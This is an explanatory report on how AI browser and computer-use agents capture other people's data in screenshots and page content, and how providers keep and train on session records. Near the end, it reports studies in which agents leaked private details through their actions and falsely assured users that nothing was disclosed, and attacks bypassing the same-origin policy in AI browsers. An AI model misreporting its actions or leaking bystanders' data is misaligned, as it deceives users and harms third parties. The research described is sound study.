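# Screenshots and other people's data in AI browser and computer-use sessions

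## Agent sessions, the records they create and the people who appear in them

AI agents that operate a browser or a computer are programs, built on large language models, that use a screen much as a person would. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a restaurant table, tidying an inbox or completing an expense form, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes or needs help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such agents, and by late 2026 a paid ChatGPT or Claude subscription normally includes one.

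An agent session is one run of such a system, from the instruction to the result. The agent must read what is on the screen, either from screenshots or from page content, which is the text and structure in a page's code. This material goes to the provider, the company that runs the model. The session record is whatever the provider keeps of the instructions, screenshots, page text, actions and outputs.

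Much of that record can concern people other than the user. An inbox consists mostly of messages from other people, a calendar lists guests, and a shared document may have several authors. A bystander is a person whose information appears in a session but who is not the user and has not accepted the provider's terms for that session. Someone with her own ChatGPT account is still a bystander when her email appears in a colleague's session.

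### Who chooses what the provider receives

In an ordinary chat, the provider receives what the user types, pastes or uploads. Someone who wants help with a difficult email can copy one paragraph, remove the sender's name and leave out the rest of the thread. Many people won't bother, but they can choose what to share before they send anything.

In an agent session, the user names an outcome and the agent looks for what it needs to achieve it, so much of what the provider receives depends on what is on the page. Two screenshots in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the company's first browser agent, illustrate this, although OpenAI included them to show how Operator asks for confirmation before it acts. In one, the user asks Operator to delete all emails under the "GitHub Notifications" label of a Gmail account, and the screenshot shows an email about a team meeting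 as well as the notifications. In the other, the user wants to request a password reset, and various other emails are visible around the open draft. Those emails were captured because they were on the page, without anyone having pasted them in.

Users can limit what an agent encounters. In *ChatGPT agent*, its help page for a later product (copy of 5 September 2026), OpenAI advises against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything" and recommends enabling only the apps that a task needs. This helps, though perhaps less than hoped. The same page describes a modest request to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking the user's calendar and recent emails. The agent then encounters information about the dinner guests and anyone else who has recently written to the user.

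Some agent tasks focus on other people. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its newer agent to signed-in websites. The suggested uses in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) included finding profiles of people who fit a job description and are open to work. On the same day, the company let Plus and Pro users set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a monitored Slack channel, so a correspondent can start a session just by writing to the user.

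A chatbot user can expose just as many people by uploading a whole folder of correspondence or a screenshot of a group conversation, but the user chooses what to upload. In an agent session, the agent selects the material page by page, often while the user is doing something else.

### The parties to a session

The user gives the instructions and has accepted the provider's terms. In many cases an employer pays for the subscription, decides which tools the agent may reach, and may also be able to look at the results. OpenAI told business customers in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that its Compliance API, an interface for corporate oversight, lets them see both conversations and actions. For the older ChatGPT agent, those logs included conversations but not individual agent actions. So a client who writes to one employee may end up in a log that the employee's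 compliance department can search.

The provider runs the model and usually examines some of what passes through it. Automated classifiers score content or actions for suspected misuse or danger, and content they mark as a possible violation is called flagged content. In human review, the provider's staff or contractors read session content. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes both kinds of checking at the product's launch. A separate "monitor model" checked for suspicious behaviour and could pause a task, and OpenAI used automated and human review to look for new threats.

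OpenAI states in its help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (copy of 28 November 2026) that each website ultimately decides whether to admit traffic from its agent. A webmail service can therefore block the agent, but the people whose messages the service stores have no comparable control.

The risk categories OpenAI first set out don't account well for bystanders. The Operator system card sorts risks by who might be "misaligned": the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be adversarial. Other people appear mainly as potential victims of an action. In a test of 100 prompts without safeguards, OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance, including an email sent to the wrong recipient. The card also says users may not compromise other people's privacy, and it reports that Operator refused every request in a test set on searching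 for sensitive personal data. Neither concern covers the ordinary case, in which a screenshot includes a third person's message even though the user means well, the agent works properly and the website isn't adversarial.

Takeover is a period in which the user controls the agent's browser and the provider says it takes no screenshots. OpenAI introduced it for entering login credentials or payment details, which shows that the designers were thinking mainly of the user's information. It is a sensible way to protect the user's secrets, but it does little for people whose information appears in an inbox after the user logs in and hands back control.

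### The products, from Operator to dots

Anthropic demonstrated a model operating a computer in October 2024. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) remarked that its interface closely resembled Anthropic's demonstration. Operator read pages through screenshots and worked in what is now usually called a cloud browser, which the agent operates on the provider's computers.

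On 17 July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent, which it opened to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers that day and to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, according to the release notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The new product could also use connectors, which let the agent read sources such as email and document stores through a programming interface instead of a web page. A bystander's data can therefore enter the record through a connector, without a screenshot.

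The Claude for Chrome extension puts Anthropic's agent inside the user's own browser. Anthropic began a pilot on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Anthropic said its staff had been using early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings and draft email responses, all of which are hard to do without handling somebody else's information.

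The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, has since become a standard part of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* (copy of 24 November 2026) describes a side panel that reads the open tab with no extra setup and has built-in knowledge of how to navigate Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub. On most paid plans, the panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing whole tasks to the model. These sessions appear in the user's history and are tied to the account rather than the machine, so a user can begin one in Chrome and continue it on a phone. Google builds its counterpart, Gemini in Chrome, into the browser itself.

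A cloud browser begins with no accounts open. OpenAI says its version does not use the tabs, browsing history, cookies or existing sign-ins of the user's personal browser. An extension, by contrast, works in the browser where the user already reads mail and edits shared documents, so other people's information may already be open in another tab when the session starts.

OpenAI also released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025 (The Next Web, *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). On 9 July 2026, it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August and that the browser's agent functions would move into ChatGPT and the coding product Codex (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

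ChatGPT Work, the replacement, launched on the same day in July. It is an agent for longer jobs that can work across email, files and connected apps, and on the web it has a cloud browser. The desktop version adds a built-in browser and can click and type in the user's other applications. From 20 August, it could also read and search iMessage and SMS conversations on recent Macs through an Apple Messages plugin listed in OpenAI's release notes.

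OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent more quietly. By 5 September 2026, its help page described the product as "no longer available" and directed readers to ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser. OpenAI's release notes for that summer give no date for the withdrawal. The rest of the help page still describes the old product in the present tense, including its monthly message limits, so provider documentation in this area can be out of date even when it appears current.

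On 25 August 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser became able to work on websites that require a login, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. The agent pauses at the sign-in page, and the user enters a username and password in a secure form. These go straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model cannot see them. The login persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Users of ChatGPT agent could already log in through takeover. Access to logged-in sites matters for bystanders because private correspondence, patient portals and customer records mostly require a login.

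In an early trial described in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, where login panels failed to appear or the interface froze. On an iPhone, he signed in to one site with a simple password form and to another after several rounds of a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated visitors out). The agent then collected the analytics he had asked for, and both logins carried over to his Mac. The analytics probably exposed few other people, but the steps would be the same for an inbox.

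The newest products make it less clear when a session begins and ends. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI unveiled dots, always-on agents that each get their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). By December they had reached Plus subscribers almost everywhere, including the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom (InfoCity, 2026, *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus*, in Russian). The uses InfoCity describes include following negotiations with prospective clients, reminding the user of past promises, finding deals in which the correspondence has gone quiet and drafting emails to revive them, work that draws largely on what the clients wrote.

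Competitors are building similar products. Kiến Thức's *OpenAI ra mắt dots trên nền GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, lists Meta's Muse, which has been available in the United States since 8 September, and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, which has been in testing since 11 August and whose agents log in to applications and operate them as a person would.

### The person on the screen

Suppose a woman emails a friend about a medical diagnosis and names the illness in the subject line. Two days later, the friend asks an agent to find a flight confirmation in the same inbox. When the agent opens the list of messages, the woman's name and subject line appear on the screen, though the task has nothing to do with her. The agent may ask the friend for permission to open the website, but it doesn't ask her. She has never dealt with the agent's provider and probably has no way of knowing that the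 session took place.

If the agent had used a connector and searched only for the airline's name, it might never have retrieved her message. But the friend may not have made that choice either. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work selects when to use the cloud browser and may use a connected app instead. Whether her diagnosis enters a session record can therefore depend on which tool the software selects.

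If it does enter the record, what happens to it there, and does she have any say in the matter?

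## How an agent captures what is on the screen

The woman's diagnosis can enter a session record because an agent has to copy a page before acting on it. The model that chooses each click can't see the browser directly, so software on the user's or provider's computer has to send it a copy of the page, and a new one whenever the page changes.

### The capture loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a cycle. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns one or more actions, such as clicking a spot or typing a sentence. The program carries them out in order, takes a screenshot of the updated screen and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. The first action it returns is often to take a screenshot.

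Consumer products work in much the same way, but use the provider's software instead of the developer's. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) outlines a general version in which the software describes the current page to the model, receives an instruction, carries it out, and then either stops or starts again.

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, calls this repetition the "agent loop". Claude can also bundle several actions into one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. This reduces the number of captures, but it probably makes little difference to who appears in them, since the agent still has to see each new page it opens.

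Every capture is added to the context, the material the model uses to choose its next action. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) uses the term "interaction history" for the record that browsers with a built-in agent keep of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface don't need to resend earlier captures. According to Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide to connecting OpenAI's model to a hosted browser, OpenAI keeps the conversation state on its servers and each turn carries only the new material. Microsoft's *Computer use* describes the same loop, with a parameter that links each request to the previous response.

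A person who opens an inbox to find one email will glance past the other subject lines and forget most of them. The agent's screenshot of the inbox remains available at later steps, even after the agent leaves the inbox, unless the software trims or compresses the session history to save space.

### Four ways to read a screen

A screenshot captures everything visible in the window, including senders' names, preview lines and profile photographs. It omits messages further down until the agent scrolls to them. Operator relied heavily on screenshots. When it had to copy a long string, such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters from the image instead of copying and pasting them, and OpenAI found that it made mistakes as a result.

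Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them, so that clicks land in the right place. A smaller picture is unlikely to hide many names, because the model still has to read the page.

An agent can also read page content. The DOM, or document object model, is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. The accessibility tree is a simplified version that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. *GapLeak* (2026) describes three agents that use one or both of these trees. Browser Use, an open-source program, reads both. DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension, reads the DOM of the active tab. Agent-E, also open source, condenses both trees into a shorter text for the model.

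An agent that reads a page's code can capture more than a screenshot would, such as the lower half of a long thread or the full email address behind a first name. Ukani and colleagues came across a harmless case while testing ChatGPT agent, which could read a page's source code as well as view screenshots. They built a shoe shop page that hid the price until the visitor answered a permission request, and the agent found the price in the code without answering.

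Text is also easier to filter than a picture, so capturing page text can include less than a screenshot would. OpenAI offers developers a set of tools for reading page text, and the developer's own software exposes only selected operations to the model. Depending on how carefully the developer sets this up, the model could receive a single message or the whole page.

A connector retrieves data without opening the page, so a search for one sender can leave out the rest of the inbox. OpenAI recommends using a connected app or plugin instead of the cloud browser whenever the app or plugin can do the task directly (copy of 28 November 2026). How much this helps depends on the query. An agent that asks for all of last month's mail may retrieve data about far more people than one screen would show. It may also receive the full text of each message, while the inbox page would have shown only a subject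 line and a preview.

An agent that controls a whole desktop can also capture what is on the screen outside the browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Computer plugin that reads and operates desktop applications and, on a Mac, needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. Other people's data may appear in a chat window, a customer spreadsheet or a notification that arrives during the task.

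The same OpenAI guide describes a narrower tool, the Appshot, which attaches only the frontmost Mac window to a chat. An Appshot combines two of these routes by including both a screenshot and any text the application makes available. OpenAI suggests capturing a Slack thread and asking what the participants decided and whether a reply is necessary, a use that depends on capturing other people's messages.

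Computer History, a feature in the same app, captures activity over time so that ChatGPT can find earlier work. It is off by default and covers only the apps and websites the user includes. OpenAI advises users to pause it for sensitive work or communications unless the people involved have agreed.

### An invented example: answering the landlord

This example and its numbers are invented. A tenant asks an agent to answer her landlord's email about a boiler inspection. The agent opens her inbox, and the first capture shows 25 senders, including the landlord. It opens the landlord's thread, and the second capture adds three people, a plumber and two other tenants. The agent then opens a shared document the landlord has linked to check the inspection date, and the third capture adds comments from six more residents.

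The agent has now captured 34 bystanders, and the task needs information from one of them. It takes a fourth capture when it returns to the thread to reply, and a fifth after typing the draft. If the inbox list isn't visible beside the thread, only the landlord and the three people copied in appear again in both, and the five captures contain 43 appearances by 34 people.

The tenant would have seen the same names if she had answered the email herself, and her email service already stores the messages, but now the agent's provider also receives a copy. Thirty-four is the number of people whose details the agent captured on the way to the information it needed, and it doesn't measure harm. Most of the 25 senders contribute only a name and a subject line, which may be about a shop delivery or a diagnosis.

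The total also depends on the route:

| Route | What the agent takes in | Bystanders captured |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Inbox list, thread and document comments | 34 |
| Page content, unfiltered | The same pages, plus any text that is in the code but off screen | 34 or more |
| Connector, searching for the landlord | The thread, and possibly the document | 4, or 10 with the document and its comments |
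| Whole desktop | The same pages, plus other visible windows and notifications | 34 or more |

The connector does best here because the user named the person she wanted to reply to. If she had asked which emails needed a reply, the agent would have had to look at all 25 senders, whichever method it used.

### Where the capture happens

Where the browser runs affects which accounts are open and who can filter a capture before it leaves the machine. A cloud browser captures the screen on the provider's side, so the user's computer never holds the image and no software on it can mask part of the image first. OpenAI's cloud browser can also keep working after the user closes her laptop or turns off her phone, so she may learn which pages it opened only from the final result.

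An extension captures pages in the user's usual browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (copy of 29 November 2026) warns that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working goes into the screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. When the user opens the side panel, Claude starts taking screenshots of the active tab to understand the page. A user who opens the panel while reading a friend's email may therefore share the email before typing anything.

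Anthropic warns that Claude can see private information "belonging to you or others" and strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, that advice would rule out nearly every inbox and shared calendar, although Anthropic built the extension to work with both.

The ChatGPT desktop app can use its own built-in browser or, through an extension, the user's Chrome. Both run on the user's machine. The built-in browser keeps separate cookies and logins and does not use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (copy of 21 July 2026). The Chrome extension does use that profile, including open tabs and existing sign-ins. The built-in browser is probably safer for looking up a train time, since it starts without access to the user's mail, but most of that advantage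 disappears once the user signs in to mail there.

Developers who call the model from their own program, through an API, run the loop themselves. Their code takes each screenshot and controls what is sent, so they could crop or mask the image first. They also become another party handling the data, since a bystander's message passes through their system on its way to the model's provider. In a 2025 copy of its *Computer use* guide, Anthropic asked developers to inform end users of the relevant risks and obtain their consent before enabling the tool. This request doesn't cover the other people whose messages are in an end user's inbox.

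### Takeover and secure sign-in

Providers have built a few barriers that keep information from the model. One was takeover in ChatGPT agent, which kept typed passwords out of the screenshots. Once the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, according to OpenAI (copy of 5 September 2026), and the screenshots resumed.

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work now handles most logins through the secure form described earlier, which hides the password from the model. Before the form appears, a separate review model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and a preview. Claude in Chrome works similarly with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login. Anthropic says passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context.

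Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that an account stays open after the user logs in through OpenAI's form. The cookie that keeps the user logged in is stored on a remote machine and can reopen the account without the password or the second factor. By default, though, the agent asks before it visits a new website.

None of this covers the tenant's 34 correspondents, because they all appear on screen after she has logged in, when the agent opens the inbox, the thread and the document.

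The difference has a practical reason. Software can recognise a password field, and the model never needs the password itself. Other people's messages are spread across the page without any such marker, and the model often needs at least one of them to do the task. Hiding every message would protect those people but prevent the agent from answering the landlord.

The tenant could keep some people out of the screenshots by taking control, opening the landlord's thread herself and then handing the browser back. If the inbox list is no longer visible, the agent captures ten people instead of 34. But she would be doing much of the task herself, and she would need to be sure that screenshots stop while she is in control. OpenAI's help page for the newer cloud browser explains how to take control through a link but does not say that they do.

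Watch mode, an earlier safeguard in Operator, paused the agent on certain sites, including email services, when the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI introduced it because the agent could share sensitive information on those sites by mistake. A user who is watching can stop the agent from emailing the wrong person, but the agent still captures the inbox.

### What researchers have found in the traffic

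Provider documentation explains what an agent should capture, but researchers have to intercept the traffic to find out what browser tools actually send. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Big Help or Big Brother?* for ten popular Chrome extensions that summarise pages and answer questions about them: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA, Wiseone, TinaMind and Copilot. Each had between 30,000 and 4 million installations. The study mostly tested page reading, which is simpler than what an agent does, but an agent in an extension has to read the page too.

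The researchers visited 20 websites with each extension, for a total of 200 experiments. Ten sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten were private spaces, including Gmail, Slack, Facebook and a university health portal, where the researchers logged in with their own accounts. On each site they asked the extension to summarise the page, then asked a follow-up question about its contents. A program between the browser and the internet decrypted the traffic, so they could see what data left the computer and where it went.

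Nine of the ten extensions sent the user's request and page data to their maker's server, which could pass them to a separate model company. A single request for a summary could therefore send a bystander's email to two companies. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent requests straight to ChatGPT.

HARPA collected the full DOM on all 20 sites, including health records and personal messages, although its Chrome store listing said it did not collect or sell user data. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica also extracted page contents on every site. The researchers saw assistants collect email addresses and entire email threads. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax refund page.

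TinaMind captured only the part of the page in view, and often missed some of that. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a screenshot with full page code, though TinaMind's extraction was also less thorough. Several extensions missed details on Netflix, Tinder and the Chase bank site because they didn't read certain sections that the page's code keeps separate. So a dating match's data may have gone uncollected because of a technical shortcoming, which a later version could fix.

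Perplexity's extension had a more reliable limit. When the user asked for a summary, it sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page without the user's login and so could not open a private inbox. That works for a news article but is useless for answering a landlord's message. Wiseone asked for the user's consent on each new website, which gives her a real choice but gives none to the people who wrote to her.

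In the first version of the paper, none of the ten extensions appeared to monitor browsing unrelated to their own features, although some started by themselves when the user made a web search. The email threads left the computer in experiments where somebody had asked for a summary. Euronews (2025) reported that Merlin and Sider "did not stop recording activity when users went into private spaces", which could suggest more constant surveillance than the paper found.

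Merlin also sent the user's raw question to Google Analytics, and HARPA and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another outside analytics service. *Comet privacy*, a blog post about one small traffic test, reports that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the address of the open tab to Perplexity's own suggestion service. An address contains much less information than a page, but the address of a profile or shared file can include a person's name.

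Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, looked for similar sharing on 20 chatbot websites with a controlled test prompt. According to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*, 17 of the sites shared information with at least one third party, and three sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that replays visits to a website. An agent's answer that quotes a correspondent would appear in a similar conversation, but the study tested chatbot sessions and did not examine whether such an answer would reach the same companies.

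There is less evidence on agents themselves. Ukani and colleagues examined eight in 2025: ChatGPT agent, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase's Director, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and Anthropic's computer-use tool. They made 15 measurements and found 30 privacy problems, with at least two in every product. Seven worked only with a model on somebody else's servers, so using them meant sending page information off the device. Browser Use also allowed a model on the user's own machine. The researchers determined where the models could run from documentation and source code, so the finding establishes that data leaves the computer but not how much of each page is sent.

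Ukani and colleagues also tested whether agents pass personal details on to websites. They told each agent facts about a fictional user, Sarah, earlier in the conversation, then sent it to look for cheap shoes on pages that asked for personal information. Anthropic's computer-use tool and Director gave away her email address, login details, sexual orientation and race, among other things, and Director also gave away her credit card number. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and ZIP code, and only when the page required them before showing the price. An agent that has just captured a friend's phone number has it in the same context as the user's details, so it could plausibly disclose that too, but the experiment tested only Sarah's data.

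An agent can also reveal what it has read without typing it anywhere. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether an agent's actions on one website revealed private information from another, even when the user had forbidden disclosure and the task did not need it. For instance, an agent that has read about a friend's pregnancy might go straight to the baby section of a gift shop. In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked, the agent's final response falsely assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. This suggests that users can't rely on an agent's own report of what it shared.

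Ordinary browsers use the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's information. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with AI features and found that four gave attackers ways around this policy. They carried out a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas, which has since been withdrawn, in which one website stole information from another embedded in it. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Some agents also mixed information from different sites. In Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, Roesner, one of the researchers, attributed this to the way the agents revise and compress their memory.

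Neither Vekaria and colleagues nor Ukani and colleagues counted how many people other than the user appeared in the material. Both studies are more than a year old, products in this field change every few months, and ChatGPT agent no longer exists. The studies still establish that a simple request can send whole private pages out of a browser. Ukani and colleagues leave tracing what happens to page content once it is off the user's device to future work, so the main evidence for that stage is what the providers say they do.

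## How long providers keep session records and when they train on them

On most personal accounts, the retention period starts only when the user deletes a session. OpenAI and Anthropic keep undeleted sessions in the user's history indefinitely, while Google deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. If the friend who searched her inbox for a flight confirmation never deletes that session, the screenshot showing the woman's diagnosis could stay in the friend's history for years.

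Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers business accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose prompts and outputs must by default be kept for at least 30 days for safety work, and *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, covers records for employers. Most of Google's retention periods are in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI covers consumer accounts on a help page and its API in the developer documentation. None of these periods depends on whose information a session contains.

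| Provider and account | Normal period | After the user deletes | Longer periods | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 90 days | None given | 5 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: ordinary ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; security or legal needs | 28 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | None given | None given | None given | 28 November 2026 |
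| OpenAI: API | Abuse logs up to 30 days; Responses API data at least 30 days by default | Depends on the feature | Legal needs; protection from harm | 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days | Flagged content 2 years, its scores 7; training copies and feedback 5 | 10 July 2026 |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days from receipt | Same period | Flagged content 2 years, its scores 7 | 8 June 2026 |
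| Anthropic: Covered Models | At least 30 days | Same minimum | Safety investigations; legal needs | 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Cowork transcripts for employers | Local: 6 years or the employer's own limit; remote: no default limit | Separate rules | None given | 29 November 2026 |
| Google: Keep Activity on | 18 months by default | Reviewed chats stay | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | 5 May 2026 |
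| Google: Keep Activity off | 72 hours | Same period | Feedback and attached chats up to 3 years | 5 May 2026 |

### From 90 days to no stated period

When OpenAI launched its Operator agent in January 2025, Futurism reported, citing TechCrunch, that the company could store chats and screenshots for up to 90 days even if the user deleted them. The limit for deleted ChatGPT conversations was 30 days. OpenAI said that agents were relatively new and its teams needed time to understand and review how people might abuse them.

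That is a fair reason to keep the user's instructions for longer. It less clearly justifies keeping screenshots that show other people's emails in the user's inbox, although an attack on an agent can arrive in one of those emails, and a reviewer may need to see the page to understand what went wrong.

The 90-day rule carried over to ChatGPT agent, where it covered the chat, the agent's browsing history and the screenshots. Deleting a chat also deleted its screenshots. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent but does not say that it cleared the old records, so a session from the summer of 2025 is presumably still in the user's history unless they deleted it.

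OpenAI gives no specific retention period for the cloud browser that replaced it, saying only that it handles information from websites according to the user's ChatGPT data-control settings (copy of 28 November 2026). OpenAI's consumer page describes those settings mainly as a way to manage model improvement. The same page gives the 30-day rule for deleted chats but mentions neither screenshots nor the cloud browser.

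A ChatGPT Work session probably counts as a chat, so the 30-day limit would apply. But OpenAI may have carried over its 90-day rule for agents, and neither page specifies which period applies. Under the 90-day rule, a bystander's data would stay on OpenAI's systems two months longer, after the user thinks the session is gone.

Deleting the conversation may leave the agent able to reopen the user's inbox, because the user clears the cloud browser's saved logins in a separate menu.

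### Copies that outlast the user's deletion

Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. If its automated systems have flagged the session as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven (copy of 10 July 2026). The retained inputs and outputs could include an email captured in the session, even if only the user's instruction caused the flag.

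Claude in Chrome has a mode in which Claude approves its own actions, and this is the default for the Cowork side panel. In this mode, an automated check examines each action before it runs. The check can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep another copy of it in the record of the check (copy of 21 November 2026). Anthropic gives no separate retention period for this record, so it is unclear whether deleting the session also removes that copy.

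Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Google says her deletion doesn't remove these chats because it disconnects them from her account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the user's identity, but a correspondent's name remains in any email quoted in the chat.

According to Google, Gemini in Chrome collects the content and address of the current tab and any other tabs the user shares. Google logs the page content to the user's account "temporarily", without saying for how long. This content doesn't appear in the account's activity record, so users can review their chats but can't use the record to check which pages Google still holds.

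Users can also unintentionally extend the retention period by sending feedback. Google normally keeps a chat for 72 hours if Keep Activity is off. But if a user sends feedback about a poor answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and may keep reviewed material for up to three years. If she complains about a bad summary of an email, Google could therefore keep the email itself for longer. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

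Deleting the original message doesn't necessarily delete the provider's copy. Google says that deleting data in a connected app, such as Gmail, doesn't remove the copy in Gemini's activity record. Similarly, if someone deletes or edits a Slack message that is already in a transcript from Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that takes part in Slack conversations, the transcript doesn't change. Anthropic says that messages from other people, including guests, become part of the transcript and that it holds them as the organisation's data. During the beta, these transcripts have no automatic retention period.

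Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, which can also use Claude in Chrome, stores session transcripts as plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default. Anyone with access to the transcript folder could read them, whatever happens to the copy on Anthropic's servers.

### What the training settings cover

Training is harder to reverse than storage because it changes the model itself. If a user deletes a Claude chat, Anthropic will not use it to train future models, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. When users decide whether to allow training, they also decide for everyone else who appears in the session.

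OpenAI gave incompatible accounts of whether it trains on ChatGPT agent data by default (copy of 5 September 2026). It said it used Plus and Pro users' data, including screenshots, to improve its models "if you've opted in". But its answer on human review said authorised people could access content to improve model performance "unless you have opted out". A user who has never opened her settings would be excluded from training under the first wording but included under the second.

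The opt-out version is probably the accurate one. The page also included instructions for turning off "Improve the model for everyone" and an assurance that new conversations and their screenshots would then stay out of training. In October 2026, OpenAI again wrote "unless you have opted out" on its consumer page. The cloud browser follows the same data controls, so the friend's inbox may be available for training unless she has changed the setting.

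Atlas, the browser that OpenAI withdrew in August 2026, had a more cautious default for pages the user merely visited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (copy of 5 July 2026) describes a separate "Include web browsing" switch, which was off by default and worked only if the user had also enabled general model improvement. Even with the switch on, OpenAI said it would not train on pages that opted out of GPTBot, its web crawler. This let a website opt out for the people whose messages it displayed, who couldn't opt out themselves.

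If a user attached a page to a question in the Atlas sidebar, the general chat setting, not the extra switch, applied to the page's contents. OpenAI mentions no separate browsing switch for the cloud browser.

Atlas also offered opt-in browser memories, notes about the user's browsing that ChatGPT could draw on in later conversations. OpenAI's servers summarised each page, then deleted the page contents immediately and the summaries within seven days. The memories drawn from those summaries remained, though the user could archive or delete them. Deleting all chats did not remove the memories. On recent Macs, users could have the summaries made on their device, so that the page contents never reached OpenAI's servers.

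OpenAI said its filters were designed to keep out government identity numbers, bank details, addresses and medical records, among other things. A filter that worked as intended should have caught the woman's diagnosis. OpenAI's examples did not include ordinary names, so a note that the user was planning a named friend's birthday might have passed. If general model improvement was on, OpenAI could also train on memories used in a chat.

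In 2025, Anthropic began asking its personal users to choose whether it could train on their data. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October of that year to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allow training, Anthropic may keep their data for up to five years in a de-identified form. This applies to new chats and to older ones that the user resumes, so resuming an old chat could bring its earlier contents under the longer period.

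De-identification may do little to protect people who write to the user. Anthropic says it uses tools and automated processes to filter or obscure sensitive data, but it does not say how they treat other people's names and messages. A signed email would still show who sent it after the link to the user's account was removed.

Google gives users less choice, because its Keep Activity setting controls both storage and the use of future chats for training. Gemini Agent, the experimental feature with a remote browser, works only when the setting is on (page updated 5 May 2026). The connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, also requires it, so a user apparently can't have Gemini search her email without also allowing training. On Android, Gemini can operate some apps by taking screenshots. Google says trained reviewers examine these screenshots and the company uses them to improve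 its services if Keep Activity is on.

OpenAI does not train on content from its business workspaces or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has much the same policy for its commercial services, except for material that customers report to it. A client's email is therefore less likely to end up in a model's training data if the recipient opens it in an AI session on a work account, although the employer may keep it longer.

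### Screenshots sent through an API

Different terms apply to developers who build their own agents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (copy of 25 November 2026) describes computer use as a tool whose screenshots are "captured and stored in your environment, not by Anthropic". Read alone, this wording is easily mistaken to mean that Anthropic never holds the screenshots.

The capture loop sends each screenshot to Claude as an image in an API request, according to Anthropic's guide to the tool. That makes the screenshot part of a prompt, so Anthropic's rules for prompts apply to it.

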